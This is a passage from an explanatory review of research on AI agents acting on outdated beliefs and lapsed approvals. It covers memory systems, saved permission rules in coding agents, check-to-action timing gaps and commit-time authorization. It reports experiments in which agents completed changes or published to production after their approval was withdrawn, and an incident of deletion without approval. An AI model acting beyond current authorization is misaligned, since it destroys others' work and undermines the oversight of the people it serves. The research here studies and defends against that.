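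| StateGraph | When new evidence arrives | Finding affected beliefs in 40 cases, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | CUPMem, rebuilt: 64.3 | 79.5 |
| TRACE | When an agent returns | STALE Type II, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Best of five simpler policies: 30.0% | 52.3% |
| Progression of States | After every step | Simulated household tasks, Qwen3.7-Plus | Best of five other methods: 72.4% | 88.8% |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. None of the tests used the strongest models of late 2026. Tether, PACMI and StateGraph share a first author, Yiqi Wang, and each paper introduced its own benchmark, so their results aren't three independent confirmations. Competing systems rebuilt as baselines can also be weaker than the originals. For instance, PACMI's "CUPMem-style" baseline leaves out the search for downstream effects, an important part of CUPMem.

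Following links also contributes little to PACMI's high score. With link-following switched off, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be due to chance. Each case had only six old notes, so the agent usually saw the new fact anyway. A separate check for outdated assumptions in the question mattered far more. Of the 100 questions that contained such an assumption, the agent got 3 wrong with the check and 50 wrong without it.

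The benefit of Progression of States depended on the task and the model. On the household tasks, its lead over the best alternative was 16 percentage points with Qwen3.7-Plus but 1.5 with GLM-5.3, which already solved 95.5% of them. Removing the consistency check lowered Qwen's score by 15 points on these tasks but by only half a point on medical diagnosis. On a test of diagnosing software failures, the full system used five times as many tokens as an agent that reread its whole history.

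### Missed and invented links

In Fallout's main test, the links are easy to find because the user states each one in the same message that asks for the check. Tether's writing model recorded 99.8% of them. In a variant, the user described some of the links in a separate session. When that session came before the check, the model recorded 84% of the links and the agent published 9.4% of the failing downstream objects. When it came after, the model recorded 66% of the links and the agent published 22% of the failing objects.

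Missing links caused nearly all the harm. The agent published 40 of the 81 failing objects that had a link missing from the record, but only 1 of the 370 whose links were all recorded. When a relation arrived late, the writing model often recorded it as a separate fact without attaching it to the earlier verdict. Long jobs probably produce many late relations. An agent might record what the dashboard shows on day 1 and learn only on day 3 which machines it covers.

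Small gaps add up along a chain. If the model misses each link with probability p, a chain of d links is broken somewhere with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

For p = 10% and three links, this is 27%. An agent without links published 71% of the failing objects at that distance or further, so an agent with these gaps would publish roughly 0.27 × 71% = 19% of them. When the researchers randomly deleted 5%, 10% and 20% of the links from a nearly complete record, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of all failing downstream objects.

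Invented links did much less damage. Adding 20% more links at random doubled the number of checks per unaffected object, from 0.15 to 0.30, but didn't make the agent publish more failing objects. So when a belief permits a risky action and the agent can recheck the belief, the writing model should include doubtful links. If the agent can't recheck the belief, an invented link may make it lose good information.

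StateGraph had more trouble finding links, because its cases often leave them unstated. Its first search found only 62.5% of the true links, and its final set scored 61.7 on F1, a measure that falls with both missed and invented links. It scored 79.5 for finding affected beliefs, which is surprisingly high. Wang, Zhao and colleagues explain that many links lead to beliefs that stay valid anyway, so those links count only towards the F1 score for links. That may be right, but they no longer have a record of how many times they ran each test, and the same model proposes and verifies the links. People also found the task hard. Their agreement on the type of dependency was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

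*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested separately how well models extract changes and how well a program follows links. On logic problems with edited premises, GPT-4o recorded 4,355 of the 4,361 relevant removals. An invented conversation between three engineers debugging a system was harder. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of four older models, correctly classified everything that happened in a turn only 63% of the time.

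Given the correct links, a program that followed them to the end found exactly the right dependents in all 64 scenarios, while a program that followed only one step did so in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read a short list of the links, which suggests that recording the links is harder than following them.

### Withdrawing too much

Tether's rule about newer versions is deliberately cautious. If somebody installs a new version of the dashboard, every conclusion from the old version becomes unsettled, even if the old readings were accurate. In the main test, this rule withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct. It caused no unsafe publications. But because a successful recheck doesn't clear the warning, the agent has to check again each time it relies on the verdict.

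How much this matters depends on how many checks the agent can make. In a variant that allowed at most one check for every two objects, an agent with A-Mem or Graphiti held back 31% to 39% of the unaffected objects. With Tether, the agent used its checks mainly on the doubtful objects and held back 5% of the unaffected ones.

StateGraph's developers removed one part of their system at a time. All figures are percentages, and the first combines both kinds of error:

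| Version | Score for finding affected beliefs | Valid beliefs wrongly withdrawn | Affected beliefs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.5 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| Doesn't ask whether the belief would survive | 65.9 | 19.0 | 13.0 |
| Doesn't look for other support | 68.2 | 21.0 | 10.0 |
| Marks every dependent belief as outdated | 62.8 | 25.0 | 9.5 |
| Doesn't follow links | 45.6 | 7.0 | 58.0 |

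Marking every dependent belief as outdated caught only slightly more of the affected beliefs but wrongly withdrew almost five times as many valid ones. Lin and colleagues' example of linked projects shows why this matters, because an agent that discards everything connected with an invalid receipt may repeat finished work.

Tether withdraws only verdicts that would let the agent publish something, so its mistakes usually make the agent more careful. A memory that also covers restrictions should treat them in the opposite way from permissions, keeping an unsettled restriction in force until the agent has checked it.

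### Changes that nobody records

In 11 of the 15 unsafe publications with Tether in the main test, the object itself had failed, and the user had mentioned this in passing while asking for something else. The writing model recorded the request but left the old verdict in place, an error that had nothing to do with links. Tether missed 22% of the failures mentioned this way with the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the writer, compared with 1.7% with gpt-6-luna.

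A test with 24 real security notices about the Go programming language gave a similar result. When the user forwarded a notice and asked for a recheck, the agent with Tether published none of the failing downstream objects, while the agent without links published 62%. When the user only mentioned a notice in passing, the writing model usually failed to match the listed range of affected versions to its notes. Both agents then published about two thirds of the objects that the notice directly concerned.

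TRACE depends on a record of what happened during the agent's absence, and it did worse as that record grew. In the 60-case comparison, its score fell from 73% for the shortest absences to 43% for the longest, while its token use doubled.

These systems can't react to a change unless a message or a check reveals it, but links make each check more useful. The agent discovered some of Fallout's failures only by running its own checks, and Tether carried these to the dependent objects as reliably as failures that a user reported. If six conclusions about servers rest on one dashboard, checking that dashboard may be the best use of a minute. But that check won't show that a particular server has become busy since day 1, so the agent still needs to look at server B before wiping it.

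### Why old notes should stay

An agent sometimes needs to know what used to be true. On day 12, the manager may ask why the plan included wiping server B, and the agent needs its reading from day 1 to answer. If the agent finds the server in use, it also needs that reading to work out whether something changed or the original check was wrong.

In PACMI's test, a memory system that rewrote its notes whenever new information arrived answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI. PACMI's score fell to 36% when the researchers removed its features for keeping history. Rewriting can also lose information unrelated to the change. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that revised its notes for one project and dropped the state of a report for another project, though the missing paragraph would have fit within the size limit.

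The memory should also keep what the agent observed separate from what the software calculated later. When Wang and colleagues had Tether save "unsettled" in the notes instead of calculating it at each reading, unsafe downstream publications rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The writing model treated these calculated values as part of the history and changed 53 of them back to "passed".

Old notes can still mislead an agent that sees them next to current ones. The memory can reduce this risk by labelling old notes as past and leaving them out of search results unless the question is about the past. The verifier by He and colleagues also keeps withdrawn claims, and if someone makes the same claim again, it becomes a new record with its own reasons.

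### Simpler means

Favouring recent notes helps only a little. It raised the share of correct answers from 74% to 78% in PACMI's test, and the score for finding affected beliefs from 13.1 to 16.1 in StateGraph's. Dates can also be misleading, since an old note may get a new date when the agent rewrites it.

Overwriting works well for a single value that changes, such as the refund amounts in Mishra and Mishra's tests. But it doesn't correct conclusions the agent has already drawn from the old value, and it erases the value's history.

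A cruder alternative to links is to withdraw every earlier verdict whenever anything fails. In Fallout's main test, this was as safe as Tether for downstream failures but needed 32% more checks. It was safer than Tether when some links were missing, with no unsafe publications among 451 failing downstream objects. But Fallout's failures arrive late and close together, which suits this approach. On a job where something changes every day, the method would check almost everything every time.

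Rereading an archived source lets an agent recover details that a summary dropped. On LongMemEval-S, a test of questions about long conversations, Lin and colleagues found that adding relevant archive passages to a short summary raised DeepSeek Flash's score from 0.39 to 0.60. An archive can't show what has changed since it was saved, so the agent has to check the live source for changes.

Checking again is usually the best option for something as easy to inspect as server B. Wang and colleagues estimate that, in their main test, Tether saves tokens only if a check uses more than about 5,400 tokens. They also advise verifying everything when even one failure would be unacceptable and the links may be incomplete. Links are more useful for something like a two-day security audit, which a company would rather not repeat unless one of the audit's premises has failed.

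## What an approval covers and when it lapses

On day 2 the manager approves wiping server B, and the agent's records may contain only the word "approved" and a date. By day 9, that is too little to work out whether the approval still applies. A more useful record has five parts: who gave the approval, for exactly which action, on which premises, for how long, and for which agent. For server B, it would look like this:

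| Part | Recorded on day 2 | Situation on day 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Giver | The manager, who is responsible for server B | Still responsible |
| Action | Erase server B's main disk, once | The agent's command does exactly this |
| Premises | Nobody else is using server B, as checked on day 1 | False since day 6 |
| Lifetime | Until the end of day 10 | Still running, and nobody has revoked the approval |
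| Agent | The migration agent | Same model, tools and instructions |

Four of the five parts are valid. An agent that checked only the expiry date and a list of revoked approvals would destroy the other team's data.

The manager has to decide which premises count. If the company is scrapping server B, for example, the manager may want it wiped no matter who is using it. Listing too many premises also causes trouble. One test in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tied the approval for changing a support ticket to the version number of the whole ticket. When someone edited a field that the agent hadn't read, the approval lapsed and the software refused the agent's change. This happened three or four times with each of the five models tested.

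Who gave an approval matters because a working password or token doesn't prove that anyone with authority agreed to the action. The agent at PocketOS had a working token, but nobody had approved the deletion. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that software should check separately for each tool call whether the right person authorised that action.

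### How coding agents store a "yes"

When a coding agent asks for permission, the user can usually approve the action once or tell the agent to stop asking. The makers' documentation describes what the second choice does:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user chooses | "Yes, and don't ask again" | Adding a command to the allow list | "Allow for all future sessions" |
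| Does it outlive the session? | Yes for commands, no for file edits | Yes | Yes |
| Where it applies | The whole code repository | The user's own settings, so probably every project | The current approval mode and all more permissive modes |
| What a rule can match | Command text, with wildcards | Commands that begin with the same words | A tool, a command prefix or a pattern in the arguments |

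A newer version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* gives the example of a Claude Code user who is asked to approve `npm test`, which runs a project's automated tests. If the user chooses not to be asked again, the approval covers `npm test *`, meaning the same command with anything after it. What the command does depends on the project's files. Suppose the user saves this permission while the tests use a temporary database, and somebody later connects them to the live one, as in the rebuilt Replit incident. The saved rule still matches because the text of the command hasn't changed.

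A wildcard in a permission rule can allow much more than the user intended. A rule for `git log *` allows one harmless command that shows a project's history, while `git *` allows every git command. Anthropic also warns about `devbox run *`, because devbox runs whatever command follows, including one that deletes the current folder. Claude Code offers to save a permission only when the prompt can display everything the permission would allow, but users can still write broader rules.

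According to OpenAI's *Rules*, its coding agent Codex compares a command with the opening words of each rule. Codex may suggest a rule when it asks for permission, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggestion carefully. In Gemini CLI, an approval from the read-only planning mode also applies in every other mode, but one from the normal mode doesn't apply in planning mode. Google's *Policy engine* explains that saving an approval in planning mode counts as a deliberate choice to trust the tool everywhere.

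None of these rule formats has a field for an expiry date or a premise. The closest is Codex's optional "justification", a written reason Codex may show the user but doesn't test. A Gemini CLI rule can name the subagent it applies to. Otherwise, the rules generally don't specify which agent or model they apply to, so a permission saved while using one model also applies to its successor.

If a user deletes a saved permission rule through Claude Code's permissions menu while the agent is working, the change applies from the next tool call. Codex reads its rule files at startup, so users have to restart it after editing them.

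The big advantage of saved rules over instructions in the conversation is that ordinary software enforces them. Compaction can't remove a rule from a settings file, but it apparently removed Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Rules that match text can still miss commands written differently. According to Anthropic, a rule against `git push` doesn't stop `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

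Adding a condition to an approval can also fail in Claude Code, because the program runs the action before giving the model any comment the user attached to a "yes". If the manager wrote "yes, if it's still idle", the agent would read the condition after wiping the server. For the agent to read the condition first, the manager would have to answer "no" and put the condition in the comment.

### Seventeen approvals that didn't hold

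A security advisory is a public notice in which a software maker describes a flaw. Santos-Grueiro found 17 advisories about approvals in three products: 13 for OpenClaw and two each for Cursor and Claude Code. In each case, the product did something that an approval from a person or policy didn't cover. The makers have fixed all the flaws.

In five cases, something changed after the approval. In OpenClaw, for example, a user could approve a command that ran a script. OpenClaw recorded the command but not the contents of the script, so if somebody rewrote the script, the old approval still let the new version run. OpenClaw now compares the script with a snapshot from the time of the approval. In another case, an action was waiting in a queue when somebody tightened the policy, and the action ran anyway.

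In the other 12, nothing had to change. An OpenClaw user could choose "Allow Always" for one exact command, but OpenClaw stored the permission without the command's arguments, which specify what to act on. The permission then covered the same program with other arguments, much as if agreeing to delete one temporary file had allowed the agent to delete any file. Other approvals in this group carried over to a different folder or machine, or covered arguments that the approval screen hadn't shown. In one Claude Code case, the user had approved a specific version of a plugin, but the product could instead install the latest code from a branch with the same name.

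Approvals that expired sooner would have prevented none of these 12 failures, because the approval didn't match the action even at the start. They would have reduced the risk in the other five, though somebody can rewrite a script seconds after a user approves it. Most of the repairs make the product record more about the approved action, show the user more of that action, or compare the record with what is about to run. Only three check a fact outside the approval and the request, such as the contents of the script. Somebody has to think of those facts in advance, which is an instance of the qualification problem.

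We can't tell from the collection how common such flaws are. OpenClaw may account for most of the cases because its developers publish more advisories, and Santos-Grueiro decided which cases to include. A language model independently applied the same rules and agreed with 18 of 21 decisions. The problem is older than AI agents. In 2024, Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software, had a flaw that let people rerun a job after somebody had revoked the approval for its script.

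### Permissions that end with the subtask

An agent often needs access to something for an hour and keeps it for the whole job. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes removing the access when the subtask that needed it is finished. A program called Portico sits between the model and its tools and enforces a list of rules that somebody writes before the job starts.

In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file of a software project, `api.py`, and carry it over to another, `serialization.py`:

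1. At the start, the agent can use `api.py`, its test file and the command that runs the tests.
2. It asks to read some notes about packaging. The rules never allow this, so Portico refuses.
3. It asks for `serialization.py`. The rules allow this on request, so Portico issues temporary handles, which work like tickets for reading and editing that file.
4. It uses the handles to make the change.
5. The tests pass, and Portico cancels the handles.
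6. If the agent tries an old handle again, Portico refuses. The agent still remembers the file's name but can't open it.

The model can't extend or end a permission by writing that a subtask is complete. Portico changes permissions only in response to trusted events, such as the results of tests it ran itself or a decision by an authorised person.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. The agent completed the task in all 10 runs with each version. When it later tried to reopen the file, Portico blocked every attempt, while the other version allowed them all. In six further cases, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B received an instruction to misuse an old permission, for example to change a file or send data over the network. Portico stopped all six attempts and the other version stopped none.

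These results were almost certain in advance, since cancelling permissions was the only difference between the two versions. The experiments are more informative about how much Portico hinders agents' work. On a set of coding tasks that often required access to extra files, agents with Portico completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for agents with a fixed list of permissions. The agents with Portico never went beyond what the task allowed, while those with the fixed list did so in about 8% of runs. When Portico gave no temporary permissions, agents completed 21% of runs.

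In 42 other tests on real software projects, agents completed 31 tasks with Portico cancelling permissions and all 42 without. Sometimes the rules ended a permission too early or provided no way to get it back, and sometimes the model didn't request it again. Newer models may handle this better, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all the tasks in a three-task test whether or not Portico cancelled permissions. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long it takes to write the rules, which could be the largest cost for a company.

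Ending permissions with the subtask wouldn't by itself save the data on server B, because the subtask that needs the wipe is still open on day 9. Waiting until day 9 to ask for permission would help more, because the manager could then decide using current information. But Portico grants a request automatically when the rules allow it, so the rules would have to require a fresh reading of the server or a new decision by the manager.

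### When the agent itself changes

The manager approved a wipe by a particular agent, which may be quite different a week later. The company might have switched it to a new model, or it might have saved new instructions to itself. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, address this in a proposal from July 2026. They list six kinds of change that can undermine an approval, which in the server migration could look like this:

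| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The model, instructions or memory | The company replaces the model on day 5 |
| Tools and access | The agent gets a password for the backup system |
| Delegation | The agent hands the wipe to a new subagent |
| Phase of the task | The agent moves from copying data to erasing it |
| Sources the agent trusts | The agent saves a stranger's email as a standing rule |
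| Safeguards | Somebody switches off the activity log |

Under their proposal, each approval lists the kinds of change it survives. Any other change suspends the approval, even if the next action looks harmless. Each approval also has a ceiling, which is the full set of effects the agent may ever have under it. At any moment the agent can use only part of this set:

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

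Suppose the ceiling covers reading server B's logs and erasing its main disk, but so far the agent may only read the logs. If the agent asks to erase both the main disk and the backups, it can get permission for the main disk at most. The approval can also require evidence before this permission becomes active, such as a successful test restore of the copied data, but the agent never needs evidence to give up a permission.

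Passing tests can earn the agent more permissions within the ceiling, but only the user can raise the ceiling. If passing tests could raise it too, an agent could produce the evidence for its own promotion. Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent lets it exceed the ceiling, provided that subagents get no more than their parent's permissions and that the enforcing software checks every protected action, identifies its effects correctly and is outside the agent's control. The proof doesn't show that the user would still trust the changed agent.

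The proposal has no measurements yet, and it would probably be hard to apply to long-running agents, which add to their memory all the time. Suspending approvals after every new note would stop the work. Zhang and Zhang suggest looking at whether a change can influence a protected action. But any note might do that, so the enforcing software would have to recognise which notes are relevant, which is a version of Fodor's problem. Changes of model, tools or safeguards are much easier to detect, so a company could start with those.

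### Interruptions, fatigue and outdated permission

All these proposals can lead to more requests for permission. Suppose a two-week job needs 20 standing approvals, and each depends on a fact that changes every 30 days on average:

| Lifetime of each approval | Requests during the job | Chance that the fact has changed by the time the approval expires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 280 | 3% |
| 7 days | 40 | 21% |
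| 14 days | 20 | 37% |

Daily approvals seem safest only if somebody rechecks the facts each time. A manager who gets 20 requests every morning may soon click "yes" without looking at them. The approval for server B would then have a new date every day but still depend on the reading taken on day 1.

This loss of attention, called approval fatigue or consent fatigue, is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes a week spent writing more than 80 narrow rules for Claude Code. The prompts kept coming, and the developer replaced the rules with one broad permission. Some prompts came from chains of commands that change folder and then run git. Claude Code asks about such chains because running git in a new folder can also run programs stored there.

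Anthropic found that experienced users choose full automatic approval more often, which fits this account, but those users may instead prefer to step in when something goes wrong. Neither source measures whether people read the tenth request of the day less carefully than the first.

Some agent makers have tried to make approvals last longer, while others recommend keeping them narrow. GitLab planned to save approvals to disk so that users of its agent wouldn't have to start again each session, but *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* says the work is paused. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to having an automatic reviewer handle requests, recommends narrow rules for routine commands and warns that broad ones often remove the protection the reviewer is meant to provide. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar "auto mode", in which a separate model reviews most actions instead of the user.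 This model doesn't get tired, but like the user, it may lack the information that another team has moved onto server B.

Some products limit their broadest permissions. Gemini CLI's mode for approving everything can't be saved as the default, according to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, so users have to choose it each time they start the program. Anthropic recommends using Claude Code's equivalent only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. The September 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls for any agreed scope of independent work to include a time or condition at which the agent stops unless someone renews the approval.

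The best compromise is probably to vary approvals with the harm a mistake could do. A permission to read logs can be broad and last for months, because little goes wrong if its premises become outdated. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such an arrangement, in which common harmless commands run without approval and specific dangerous ones need it or are blocked. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also always asks before using a connected app's tool that is marked as destructive.

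Permission to erase a disk should cover one erasure and be given shortly before it. This needn't cause many interruptions. In Anthropic's sample, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls a day and asked only before irreversible ones would send about eight requests a day. Each request could include the beliefs behind the action and when the agent last checked them. A manager who might quickly approve "Wipe server B?" would have a reason to have the agent look again if the request added "last checked eight days ago."

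## Checking permission at the moment of action

Suppose the manager sees that the last check of server B was eight days ago and asks the agent to look again. At 2:00:00 p.m. the agent finds the server idle. The agent takes ten seconds to write the wipe command, and another team starts a job at 2:00:05. The check was correct when the agent made it, but the wipe destroys the other team's data.

A program may check a fact and then act on it after it has changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for gaps between check and use in 66 multi-step agent tasks involving banking, travel, Slack and office work. In 56 of them, one step read something, such as a calendar, and a later step assumed it hadn't changed. Most agent work therefore probably has this gap, though usually nothing changes during it.

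### Narrowing the gap

With agents, the gap between checking a condition and acting on it is mostly the time the model spends deciding what to do. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source web agents in *Atomicity for Agents*. In one test, the user wants a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks "buy". All ten agents failed this test.

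Jiang and colleagues then had ordinary software watch the page while the model was thinking and cancel the click if anything relevant had changed. This cut the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13 and prevented the mistake in all 14 of their cases. Telling the model to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, since a model can't see a change that happens after it has read the page. Lilienthal and Hong narrowed the gap by joining two tool calls into one so that the model didn't think in between. The average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

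Checking server B again just before the wipe removes nearly all of the risk that somebody has started using it. If idle servers stay idle for 30 days on average, the chance that somebody starts using one is about 1 in 260,000 during the ten-second gap and about 1 in 20 million within 0.13 seconds. With the eight-day-old note, the chance was 23%.

The gap matters more if an attacker can time the change or if many agents work on the same records. It can also be much longer than ten seconds when an action has to wait for approval. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that read a file and asked for permission to overwrite it. While the request waited, a second session got approval for its own change and saved a newer version. When the first session's request was approved, the software confirmed who was asking, which file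 they wanted to change and that nobody had revoked the permission. It then replaced the newer version with the first session's text.

Comparing the file's current version with the approved one just before writing worked better than giving the approval an expiry time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short expiry time rejects approvals from people who review requests carefully, while a long one leaves time for somebody else to edit the file. In 300 constructed cases, the comparison blocked all 160 writes that would have overwritten newer work and allowed all 140 valid ones.

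But if the comparison and the write are separate steps, another session can still save the file between them. Checking more often doesn't solve this. An agent that looked at server B every minute from day 1 to day 9 would still have a gap between its last look and its action, just as an agent that looked only once would.

### Making the check part of the action

To close the gap completely, the check and the action have to be one indivisible step, which programmers call atomic. The web has long had a simple version of this, the conditional request, described in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014). A program sends a change together with a condition, such as the expected version of the document. The server tests the condition before it applies the change, which prevents a "lost update", where one program accidentally overwrites another's work.

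The computer that holds the data has to do this, because it can briefly make other changes wait. For server B, the company's scheduling software could stop accepting new jobs, confirm that none were running and start the wipe before accepting any more. An agent outside that software can't do the same by sending a check and then a command. Similarly, browsers give agents no general way to freeze a page, so Jiang and colleagues could shrink their gap but not remove it.

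A version check also covers only the record itself. If a manager withdraws permission to change a support ticket, the ticket's version number stays the same and the check passes. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes commit-time authorization, in which five conditions must all hold when the action takes effect:

| Condition | What it would mean for wiping server B |
|---|---|
| A live approval | Nobody has withdrawn the manager's approval, and it hasn't expired |
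| Current premises | Nobody else is using the server |
| Finished dependencies | The backup that has to come first is complete |
| An exact match to the action | The command erases the main disk of server B and nothing else |
| A path still in force | Nobody has cancelled this part of the migration |

Santos-Grueiro's program for checking these conditions is called CommitGate. For an agent that wants to close a support ticket, it works like this:

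1. The agent proposes the exact change. It can pass along the identifiers of approvals, but it can't create or alter the evidence for them.
2. Trusted software collects signed records from the systems responsible for each fact, such as the approval service and the ticket service.
3. CommitGate goes through the available approvals one at a time. For each, it checks that the evidence is complete, genuine and current, and that it covers this exact change. It selects the first approval that passes.
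4. The ticket service locks the ticket, repeats the check and writes the change before it releases the lock. If no approval passes, it refuses.

Step 3 catches problems early, but an approval that passes it can still lapse before the agent acts, so Step 4 checks permission at the moment of action. One complete approval is enough. If two managers have each approved the change and one withdraws, the agent can still make it.

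### Two current facts that authorize nothing

CommitGate examines each approval as a whole because evidence from different approvals can look complete when combined. Suppose ticket 42 is at version 7, in which a customer reports that a problem is fixed. A manager gives approval 3 to close the ticket. The customer then writes that the problem is back, which creates version 8. A second manager reads this and gives approval 4 to close the ticket anyway, but soon revokes it. Nobody remembers to revoke approval 3.

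| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket version when the manager approved | 7 | 8 |
| Is the approval still in force? | Yes | No |
| Is the ticket still at that version? | No | Yes |

A program with two separate checks would close the ticket. The first check would find that approval 3 is in force, and the second would find that the record attached to approval 4 matches the current ticket. Both are genuine and current, but no manager's approval to close version 8 is still in force.

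The program has made a mistake of logic. It has established that for every condition there is some approval that meets it:

∀ condition ∃ approval

Permission requires a single approval that meets every condition:

∃ approval ∀ condition

In Santos-Grueiro's system, each piece of evidence is labeled with the approval it belongs to, and CommitGate rejects any set of evidence that mixes approvals. A test version without this rule accepted mixed evidence and made the change. A computer-checked proof shows that with the rule on, every change CommitGate accepts has a live approval given for the current version. The proof assumes that the systems supplying the evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier.

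Zhang and Zhang similarly require a single permission to cover everything an action does, because two narrow permissions might together allow something that neither was meant to allow. So far this mistake has appeared only in constructed examples. None of the 17 security advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected involves it.

### What agents do when permission changes midway

These checks would matter less if agents reliably noticed such changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do with 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval, and the conditions under which it was given, still held. Partway through, the approval was withdrawn or one of the conditions changed.

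Each model did every task with two different changes, so there were 36 runs for each of three situations. In the first, the agent got no signal. In the second, a factual notice of the change came with the result of its preparation step. In the third, the agent had a tool for looking up the current status but had to decide for itself to use it. The service applied whatever the agent sent. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without authorization:

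| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5, answered runs only | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

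The first column overstates how careless the agents were. In 22 of the 36 runs, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change, so the agent could avoid a violation only by not finishing the task. The other 14 runs are a fairer test because the agent could have discovered the change by rereading the ticket or page. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of these 14 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

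The notices worked very well for the three stronger models, which didn't simply stop whenever anything happened. GPT-5.6 Sol found a permitted way to finish in 11 of its 36 runs with a notice, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 8. Both completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed. Qwen's 15 violations are less damning than they seem, because in 12 of them it had sent the final change together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive.

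Fable 5's results need separate treatment because Anthropic's service refused 107 of its 288 runs in this study. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that safety classifiers decline such requests, and that harmless security work can trigger "cyber", the category of these refusals. The refusals therefore don't show that Fable 5 noticed a withdrawn approval. They were about as common when nothing had changed (26 of 72 runs) as when something had (81 of 216), and 65 of the 107 came at the first request.

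Counting refusals as good behaviour would make Fable 5 look much safer than it was. Without a signal, it made the change without authorization in 17 of the 22 answered runs, or 77%. Across all 36 runs, the rate would be 50%, or 18 runs, including one in which it made the change before a later refusal. The answered runs aren't a fair sample either, because the service refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so Fable 5's percentages can't be compared directly with the other models'.

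### Looking for a change and obeying a notice

All five models had the rule in their instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 evidently understood it, because they followed it almost perfectly when a notice told them what had changed. But they differed in how often they checked for changes themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after nearly every change, so the tool worked almost as well as a notice. Sonnet 5.5 used it in only a third of the runs, and its violations fell only from 30 to 22. The study doesn't show why Sonnet checked so rarely. It may not have thought of checking, or it may have assumed that the service would reject any action it didn't have permission for.

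*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in a simulated workplace. Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment, but the session's location changed after the agent had seen the original one. With no further information at the final step, the agent succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks. A reminder to verify the location, with a link to the record, raised this to 2, and the agent followed the link only once. When the page showed the new location directly, the agent succeeded in 15. Following the link used up some of the 48 actions the agent was allowed, which may have discouraged it from doing so.

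Opus 5 checked more often in a second task, where it had to approve insurance claims after a policy limit had changed. It looked up the policy again in all ten cases without a reminder and got every amount right. Claude Sonnet 5 looked again in only one of ten and got one right, though it got nine right when the page showed the current policy. The instructions for this task mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted Opus 5 to check. How often an agent looks for changes seems to depend on the task and its wording as well as on the model, so a good record on one task is weak evidence of how the agent will do on another.

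*STT-Arena* (2026) found a more persistent form of the problem in tasks where the environment changed midway. Models often kept trying the old plan, such as taking a route that was now blocked, with nearly the same tool calls instead of first checking what had changed.

In a simpler experiment by Santos-Grueiro, the models saw an explicit warning that a required fact was no longer valid and could only go ahead or stop. Qwen went ahead in 207 of 215 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 4 and Sonnet 5.5 in none. But GPT-5.6 Sol also stopped in all 54 harmless cases, because the experiment didn't allow it to check again, and Sonnet 5.5 stopped in 32 of them.

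### Successful work without permission

An agent can do a job well and still lack permission for the last step. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents used the agent software OpenHands to fix two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then test and publish the result. In some runs, the approval to publish to the production version was withdrawn after the agent had read it. The agents had separate permission to publish to a staging version and were instructed to publish there if they lost the approval for production.

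GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 each did four runs per condition. When the release service checked only that the code and target were unchanged, the agents published to production without permission in all 12 runs, and the code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked the approval in the same step as the publication, no agent published to production without permission. After the refusal, the agents published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. In none of these runs had the agent looked up the approval's status before first trying to publish. Refusing an action at the last moment therefore doesn't have to waste the work if the agent has a permitted alternative. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence about the effect of this check.

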